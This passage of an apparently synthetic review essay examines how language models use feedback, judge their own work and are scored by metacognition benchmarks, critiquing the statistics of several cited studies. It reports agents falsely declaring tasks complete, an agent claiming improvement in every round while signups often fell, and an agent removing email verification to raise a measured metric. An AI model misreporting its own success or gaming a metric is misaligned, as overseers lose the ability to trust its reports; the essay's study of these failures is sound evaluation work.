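The wording of a revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise their answers, and all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. Stronger encouragement to switch led models to change more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse, and a neutral instruction lowered accuracy the least.

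### Good feedback that models do not fully use

In the loops without outside evidence, a model may fail because it cannot find its mistakes. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that difficulty. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, and explained the error without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the explanations in its prompt. It retried only problems it had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

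Each model's target was the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of the feedback, allowing for some faulty explanations. Every model stopped improving before reaching its target, usually after improving quickly for two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to eight problems.

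OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the remaining errors by cause, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking:

| Test | Clear feedback not used | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
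| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these percentages may come from very few problems. For example, the GPQA figures match six out of seven and one out of seven.

Jiang and colleagues call the errors in the first column "feedback resistance", but a model may understand a criticism and still be unable to solve the problem. No model scored above 20%, even after ten rounds, on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication that applied hexadecimal rules to decimal numbers.

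The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence that models hold on to rejected answers. A model could solve any four-option question by the fourth attempt by eliminating the options it had been told were wrong, but models often kept choosing the same one or two options.

This fits the experiments on disputed answers, in which models switched most readily when a user named a specific alternative. The feedback here did not include one. The failed answers also stayed in the conversation, where a model could copy them, as small models copied failed commands in Gumaan's experiments. When Jiang and colleagues drew 25 new answers and discarded any that the model had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target. The model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct that answer.

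Good feedback is still very useful. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. In a newer test on natural conversations, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

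### Three evaluators for the same agent

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) varied who decided whether to keep an agent's work. The agent, which ran on an unnamed frontier model, edited a website's signup pages to attract more signups. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated signups from four features: a clear button, page size, the number of steps and text length.

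Each run had six rounds, and the software undid any change that the evaluator rejected. In the first arrangement, the agent's own claim of improvement was enough for acceptance. In the second, a stronger model read the pages, the changes and its own past verdicts, but did not see the signups. In the third, the software accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. The averages over three runs of each were:

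| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A separate model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside measurement | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Because its verdict was always the same, it carried no information about which rounds had helped. In one run, the agent claimed six improvements. It raised signups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps and rewriting the page, but signups fell to 91 after it added an email field, a testimonial and claims about the product's popularity.

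The acceptance rates for the outside measurement are true by definition, because changes were accepted exactly when they raised signups. The final signup totals are more informative, since using the outside measurement produced the most signups even though the agent's proposals were no better, with 56% unhelpful in all three arrangements. The gain came from keeping the helpful changes and discarding the rest.

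The separate model's acceptance rates give a d' of about 0.57, but it judged only 18 changes, so it may have done no better than chance. It also had no information about how the simulator weighed the four features. A testimonial might attract real customers, but the simulator didn't reward one and penalized the larger page. When Park and Choi replaced the signup goal with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, the separate model accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes the agent accepted under its own verdict were still unhelpful.

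Outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. In one case, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and simulated signups rose. The separate model had rejected this change on the sensible grounds that it would allow unverified signups.

The outside evaluator blocked unhelpful changes, but it also gave the agent the number of signups each change had gained or lost. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran a variant in which the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted each change. Final signups averaged 110.0 in this variant and 113.0 when the agent also received the numbers, and the individual runs overlapped widely. The exact numbers therefore seem to have added little. But the agent still received accurate verdicts, so the variant does not show what blocking changes would achieve without any feedback.

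In an earlier version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the page, and final signups did not differ clearly between the arrangements. True feedback without a gate was apparently not enough, although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Park and Choi attribute the agent's claims to a bias in self-evaluation. However, they did not ask the agent to judge the same changes presented as someone else's work, so they cannot rule out that it lacked the information to judge them. If it did, relabeling the changes as a user's would not help.

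### Retrying with the failed attempt in view

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of what it costs an agent to retry a task with the failed attempt still in its context. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the probability of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If retries were independent and equally likely to succeed, p₁ would equal p₀. Yang applies the formula to a coding agent from the company Verdent AI, which reports that it solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent retries would give

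1 − 0.239³ ≈ 98.6%,

which is 17.4 points too high. Setting p₁ to 11.3% gives the reported 81.2%.

Yang presents this match as support for the model, but the 11.3% was calculated from the 81.2%, so the two had to match. Differences in task difficulty could produce the same figures, even with no failed attempts in the agent's context. If an agent started afresh each time, with a 95% chance of solving each of the easier 80% of tasks and a 2% chance of solving each of the rest, it would solve about 76.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts.

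Yang also gives results for two agents that did start each attempt afresh. If those attempts had been statistically independent, USEagent would have reached 86.7% within five attempts and OpenHands 79.0%, but they reached 49.5% and 44.1%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in task difficulty. Such differences could equally explain the smaller gap for Verdent's agent.

Clearing the context before a retry may still be good advice, since small models copy failed commands. Yang estimates that it would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks, but this assumes that fresh attempts are independent, which the results for the other two agents contradict. Running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the failed attempt in its context would measure the benefit directly.

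### When an agent reports success

Loop studies can show how much errors of judgment affect the finished work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases when they reasoned about their work, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. Failing tests and error messages alerted them to problems they had missed.

Without such checks, an agent's claim to have finished can be unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents working with simulated personal apps. When agents designed to signal completion explicitly failed, they falsely claimed success 75.8% of the time.

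*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every run complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

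A false report of success is not enough to identify which part of an agent's judgment went wrong. In one of the browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Trusting a false message from outside is a different error from overrating its own work.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents that act in simulated physical environments. Some reported success before making any progress, perhaps because they misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. InternVL3.5-38B also made the opposite error. It reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead.

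Experimenters could separate these causes by pausing an agent just before it stops and asking whether it has reached the goal. If it correctly answers "no" but then reports success, the fault lies in its decision to stop. If it answers "yes", the experimenters could show the same record to a fresh copy of the model as another agent's work. A correct "no" from the copy would suggest that the agent's judgment depended on whose work it was.

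## Why average accuracy misses the reversals

In the delayed word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, accuracy with feedback was 19.8 points lower on supplied items and 18.2 points higher on own items than without it. The test had equal numbers of each, so these changes nearly cancelled, and average accuracy was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it.

### What averages cancel out

An average over models can hide an inversion. If one judge is right 70% of the time and another 30%, their average is 50%, the same as if both were guessing. Averaging d' doesn't help, since 1.05 and −1.05 average to zero. On 10-pair lists with feedback, Llama 3.3's d' was 2.28 and Gemma 3 12B's was −0.95. Their average of about 0.67 corresponds to a weak judge that is right 63% of the time, which describes neither model.

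The main regression in the word-pair study has the same weakness. It lets accuracy vary by model and the effect of feedback vary by source and list length, but it assumes feedback has the same effect on every model. It therefore combines the benefit to Llama 3.3 and the harm to Gemma 3 12B in one estimate. The inversion appears only in the results for individual models.

Averaging over conditions can also hide a change of sign. The difference in confidence between right and wrong source judgments was tiny in both conditions, at +0.06 points without feedback and −0.06 with it. The combined difference is 0.001, which looks like a null result. It would still be close to zero if both differences were ten times larger.

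Even runs of a single model can cancel out when averaged. Two hypothetical judges, each tested on lists with five items per source, illustrate this. The steady judge has a 74% chance of being right on every question. The erratic judge gets nine out of ten right in 80% of its runs and one out of ten right in the rest. Both average 74% correct and a d' of about 1.2, but the standard deviation of d' across runs is about 0.7 for the steady judge and 1.6 for the erratic one. Llama 3.3's runs without feedback varied as much as the erratic judge's, and this spread is the only published sign that some of its runs were mostly wrong.

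A leaning toward one answer works differently, because it cannot raise overall accuracy when the sources are balanced. If a judge calls a share q of all items "supplied", whatever their source, it is right about a share q of the supplied items and 1 − q of its own, and

overall accuracy = (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 50%.

In the word-pair results, average accuracy was above chance although most models had a d' near zero. Llama 3.3 probably raised the average, as explained earlier. In the regression, its odds of a correct judgment were 4.5 times those of Gemma 3 12B, while the other four models' odds were only 1.2 to 1.6 times Gemma's. According to a caption in the supplement, a model can beat chance by favoring the more frequent source, but that doesn't explain this result because every list contained equal numbers of items from both sources.

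Outside the laboratory, transcripts seldom contain equal numbers of statements from each source. If 80% of the statements in a set of transcripts came from users and tools, a judge that always answered "supplied" would be right 80% of the time. A judge that correctly identified 70% of the items from each source would score only 70%, even though only its answers would help distinguish the sources.

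### A reversal that comes from pooling

Combining the sources can also produce a reversal that exists in neither of them. Suppose that a judge sees 10 own items and 10 supplied items, with these invented results:

| Source | Right | Wrong | Confidence in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Supplied | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Within each source, every rating is the same, so confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones and the pair formula gives a Type 2 AUC of 0.5. Pooling the sources makes 15 × 5 = 75 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 6 pairs, and 33 pairs are ties:

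Type 2 AUC = (6 + 33/2) / 75 = 0.30

The judge is more confident about supplied items, which it also judges less accurately, so it appears to be more confident when it is wrong.

Grouping the same 20 judgments by the judge's answer instead of the true source gives a third result. When the judge answers "own", it is right 9 times with a rating of 4 and wrong 4 times with a rating of 6, so its Type 2 AUC is 0. When it answers "supplied", it is right 6 times with a rating of 6 and wrong once with a rating of 4, so its Type 2 AUC is 1. In this example, the rating alone identifies the source, because all of the judge's own outputs have a rating of 4 and all of the supplied items have a rating of 6.

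Ranjan and colleagues attribute Llama 3.3's Type 2 AUC of 0.34 with feedback to a difference in confidence between its own items and supplied items. They avoided this problem in Experiment 1 by analyzing only supplied items, because models got all their own items right but were slightly less confident about them (5.51 on average, compared with 5.77 for supplied items). In Experiment 2 they analyzed both sources together, so the Type 2 AUCs from the two experiments measure different things.

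How lopsided would Llama 3.3's errors have to be to give 0.34? Suppose that each run has one error in ten judgments, that the model rates all its own items one level below all supplied items, and that it has no other information about its errors. A run with the error on a supplied item then has a Type 2 AUC of 0.22, as in the earlier example, and a run with the error on an own item has 7/9, or 0.78. If s is the share of errors on supplied items,

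0.22s + 0.78(1 − s) = 0.34,

which gives s ≈ 0.79. About four errors in five on supplied items would therefore be enough. Since Llama 3.3's confidence did carry some information within supplied items, the real share would probably have to be higher. The archived transcripts contain the ratings and answers needed to check this.

The pooled figure is still useful to someone who receives a mixture of both kinds of item and has to decide which judgments to check. It is of little use for working out why the ratings mislead, and therefore how to fix them. Separate confidence thresholds for the model's own answers and supplied answers might help if the cause is a difference between sources, but they won't if the model really mistakes its errors for successes.

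### Scoring a different outcome

A benchmark that scores only final answers could miss a reversal even if it reports results for each source separately. When Chen and colleagues presented a false claim under another role, models flagged it much more often, but their final answers were about as accurate as before.

The choice of items can cause the same problem. A fixed test set contains no on-policy items, so a model that is lenient toward its own work could seem severe when tested on it, as it could with the ready-made essays that Khullar and colleagues used.

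*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes an experiment in which a judge model more often preferred answers revised without user feedback, even though those revisions fixed the user's problem less often. The experimenters took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. Gemini 3 Flash revised each answer twice, once with the complaint in its prompt and once without. It fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. It preferred the one written without the complaint in 55.4% of cases and the one written with it in 32.5%, and called the rest ties.

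The judge's preference for the revision written without feedback could be legitimate if both revisions fixed the problem and that one was better in other ways. The experimenters therefore looked at the 215 cases in which only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in 34.0% of them and the faulty one in 62.8%.

This result needs caution because the judge saw the conversation and the two revisions but not the complaint, so it had to detect the fault without help. A separate model, which did see the complaint, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem, but on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge also preferred the revision with feedback about as often in the selected cases (34.0%) as in all cases (32.5%). If the check were accurate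 and the judge gave any weight to the fault, the figure should have been clearly higher in the selected cases. Either the judge ignored the faults or the check often misidentified them, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The experimenters' artificial data provide firmer evidence. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had a model plant four kinds of error in them, such as swapping a cause and its effect or reversing a comparison in a piece of code. Here the automatic check agreed well with a human's decisions (kappa 0.81). These are the results for the two models that revised the answers:

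| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Errors fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Judge prefers revision without feedback | 37.8% | 34.3% |
| Judge prefers revision with feedback | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| Judge prefers the only fixed revision | 54.6% of 205 cases | 80.8% of 574 cases |

The judge's preference went in the wrong direction for the larger model but the right direction for the smaller one, so the reversal is not a general rule. The judge could usually detect the planted errors. When it compared an original answer with a corrupted version that differed only in the error, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. Revisions also differ in many other ways. Those written without feedback contained more style changes, which the experimenters think often outweighed the error.

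They also found that a model is worse at judging fixes for errors it cannot fix itself. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3 8B, one made with feedback and one without, in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. It chose the correct revision in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the same error itself without feedback, and in 72.2% when it needed the feedback. An evaluation that uses similar models to revise and to judge will therefore tend to undervalue feedback on the errors where the revising model needed it.

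### What current tests of self-knowledge can register

Ranjan and colleagues say that existing calibration tests, of which they cite three, cannot detect the failures they found. The three tests cannot detect response inversion in source judgments, because none of them includes a question about who produced an item. They might detect confidence inversion, depending on what they score.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models in eight experiments, with about 250,000 evaluations. One of its main measures, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it simply answers a question and its accuracy when it also bets 1 to 10 points on its answer, averaged over eight subjects. Wang interprets the positive gap in every model as evidence of overconfidence. But an absolute difference can't be negative, and the formula doesn't include the size of the bet. Since all 16 models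 were more accurate overall when they had to bet, the gap mostly shows that models answered more accurately in the betting format.

Another measure in the set correlates a model's accuracy in a subject with its confidence on tasks that secretly require that subject, then drops the sign. A model that was most confident where it was weakest could have a correlation of −1, and it would get the same score as a model with a correlation of +1. Wang argues that the existence of a relationship matters more than its direction for this purpose, but detecting an inversion requires the direction.

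A test of flawed premises gives each model 110 flawed tasks and 110 sound ones, but the reported score is only the share of flawed tasks that the model flags. Ten of the 16 models score 100%, as would a model that flagged all 220 tasks. Readers could calculate d' if the results also included how often each model wrongly flags sound tasks.

The part of MIRROR closest to the word-pair experiment gives models true or made-up feedback on questions in one subject, then compares their bets on related and unrelated questions. The resulting "Adaptation Index" can be positive or negative. It was close to zero for most models, so Wang concludes that feedback does not update a model's knowledge of its own abilities. Gemma 3 12B had the largest value, 0.17, and its response to false feedback was 89% as large as its response to true feedback. Llama 3.3's value was −0.002.

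The index doesn't support connecting this with the word-pair results, in which feedback inverted Gemma 3 12B's answers but helped Llama 3.3. A positive value is appropriate after praise but not after criticism. If an experiment contains both, sensible responses to them will cancel out, and the average will be near zero even for a model that responds well. Separate results for praise and criticism would make the index more informative.

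(Some of Wang's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. For example, the text gives 0.937 as the highest rate of confident failure without any help, while the main results list 1.000 for DeepSeek V3.)

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, uses a measure that could show a confidence inversion. Twenty models answered 524 questions, and on most of them they then had to choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The score is

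withdrawal difference = (share of wrong answers withdrawn) − (share of right answers withdrawn)

A negative value means the model withdraws right answers more readily than wrong ones. Among the models Cacioli lists, values range from −1.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is probably noise around zero, to +39.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models judge answers they have just given, so the items are on-policy. But the battery doesn't compare these with supplied answers, and it asks each question in a new conversation without feedback, so it cannot show whether feedback changes the sign.

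The score also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. Suppose it withdraws 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a difference of 25 points. After a prompt change, it withdraws 60% and 20%, a difference of 40 points. In both cases d' is about 1.1, so the model has become more cautious without getting better at recognizing its errors.

Cacioli's results include good examples of what accuracy leaves out. DeepSeek-R1 got every question right on four of the six tasks but withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on the five tasks that let it do so. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept all their answers and bet on them. If each question had two options, as in the sample that Cacioli prints, a guesser would have a 1 in 64 chance of missing all six. The errors were therefore systematic, but a model that missed only these six of the task's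 98 questions would still score 93.9%.

Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and withdrawal difference was 0.16, which suggests that accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a model recognizes its errors. This contradicts the claim that the ranking by accuracy is "largely inverted" in the ranking by withdrawal difference, because an inverted ranking would produce a strongly negative correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did rank ninth for accuracy and first for withdrawal difference, but the models as a whole did not show this reversal.

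*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a Delegate Game instead of confidence ratings. The model sees a record of earlier questions, including whether a teammate answered correctly and, in some versions, whether the model itself did. For each new question, it can answer or pass the question to the teammate. The score is the correlation between the model's decision to answer and whether it had got the question right in a separate test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's length. The score would be negative if the model answered the questions it had got wrong in that test and passed the others to the teammate. The highest score across 17 models and four sets of questions was about 0.3.

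In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, without its old answer. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a neutral version, the prompt says only that the response got lost and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes 40% of its answers in the game and 10% in the neutral version, its score is

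(40 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 33%.

The neutral version serves as a control, because models change some answers whenever the prompt changes. A negative score would mean that being told an answer was wrong made the model more likely to repeat it. A change raises the score whether the old answer was right or wrong, so a high score doesn't mean that feedback made the model more accurate.

| Measure | Can it be negative? | Does the test include feedback? | Does it compare own and supplied items? |
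|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, accuracy gap with betting | No | No | No |
| Wang, change in bets | Yes | Yes, true and false | No |
| Cacioli, withdrawal difference | Yes | No | No |
| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Yes | Yes, in the earlier record | No |
| Ackerman, Second Chance Game | Yes | Yes, with a neutral control | No |

So the objection by Ranjan and colleagues is too broad, because the withdrawal difference and the Delegate Game could both show that a model acts with more confidence when it is wrong. But no measure in the table could have detected Gemma 3 12B's inverted source judgments.

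### A report that would show the reversals

To make the reversals visible, an evaluator would have to publish these results for each model:

- d' and c for source judgments, with their signs, and accuracy on own and supplied items separately
- Type 2 AUC within each source as well as for both together
- the same results with feedback, without feedback, and with a neutral reply in place of the feedback
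- results for items that the model has just generated, and for the same items when a new conversation presents them as supplied
- the average over runs with its confidence interval, and the spread of the individual runs

If the feedback includes the right answers, the evaluator should also choose each test item's source with a separate coin toss, to rule out the running-tally strategy described earlier.

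Repeating the word-pair test would take relatively few replies. When a model guesses, its d' on a 10-pair list has a standard deviation of about 0.76 across runs, so 25 runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3. That is precise enough to distinguish Gemma 3 12B's −0.95 from zero. For a model whose scores vary as much as Llama 3.3's do without feedback, the interval would be about ±0.6. Each run needs 20 replies, so 25 runs in each of the three feedback conditions would take 1,500 replies per model. Ranjan and colleagues collected about 24,000 per model in Experiment 2, and Wang says the full MIRROR evaluation takes about 8,000 calls and three hours.

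More realistic tasks take much more work to evaluate. In the word-pair task, the experimenter chooses which words to supply and so knows the correct answers in advance. If a model has to judge whether its own code is correct, the experimenter needs tests that work on any program it might write. Each model then judges different items, some harder than others, which makes the models difficult to compare. Showing a model each item again in a new conversation helps, because its two judgments of the same item can be compared, but this nearly doubles the number of judgments.

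Strong models also make few errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, an evaluator needs about 200 judgments to collect ten errors for a single Type 2 AUC, and must collect enough errors for each source and each feedback condition.

Testing more values also produces more false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 models in three feedback conditions gets 60 values of d'. If every model were guessing, about one or two of the 95% confidence intervals would lie entirely below zero by chance. A negative value should count as an inversion only if it appears again in new runs.

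There is a reasonable case for keeping a single score. People choosing between models have to weigh the results somehow, and a published formula is more open than each developer's private choice from a long table. An average over many judgments is also less noisy than the separate results it combines. If the test has the same mix of items as the intended use, and all errors are equally serious, overall accuracy is what a buyer wants to know.

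The overall accuracy of one model in one condition can reveal an inversion. For example, 30% correct is worse than guessing when the sources are balanced. The inversion disappears only when the evaluator averages that accuracy with results from other models, conditions or runs.

Accuracy alone is also enough to guide some decisions. In Wang's experiments with simulated agents, giving models their own scores did not reduce how often they went ahead with a task in a weak subject and failed (60.5%, compared with 60.0% without the scores). When software made these decisions instead, using only each model's accuracy by subject, the rate fell to 14.3%. Part of that drop is automatic, because passing a task on does not count as a failure. The models would also have handled 38.7% of the tasks passed on correctly. But even when the recipients solved only about half of these tasks, the overall success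 rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

Cacioli likewise proposes reporting the withdrawal difference alongside accuracy rather than in place of it, since an accurate model that never doubts itself may still be the best choice if something else checks its answers. A leaderboard could keep accuracy as the headline figure and add each model's lowest d' in any condition. The lowest of several noisy values is usually too low, so the evaluator should measure that condition again and print the new value.
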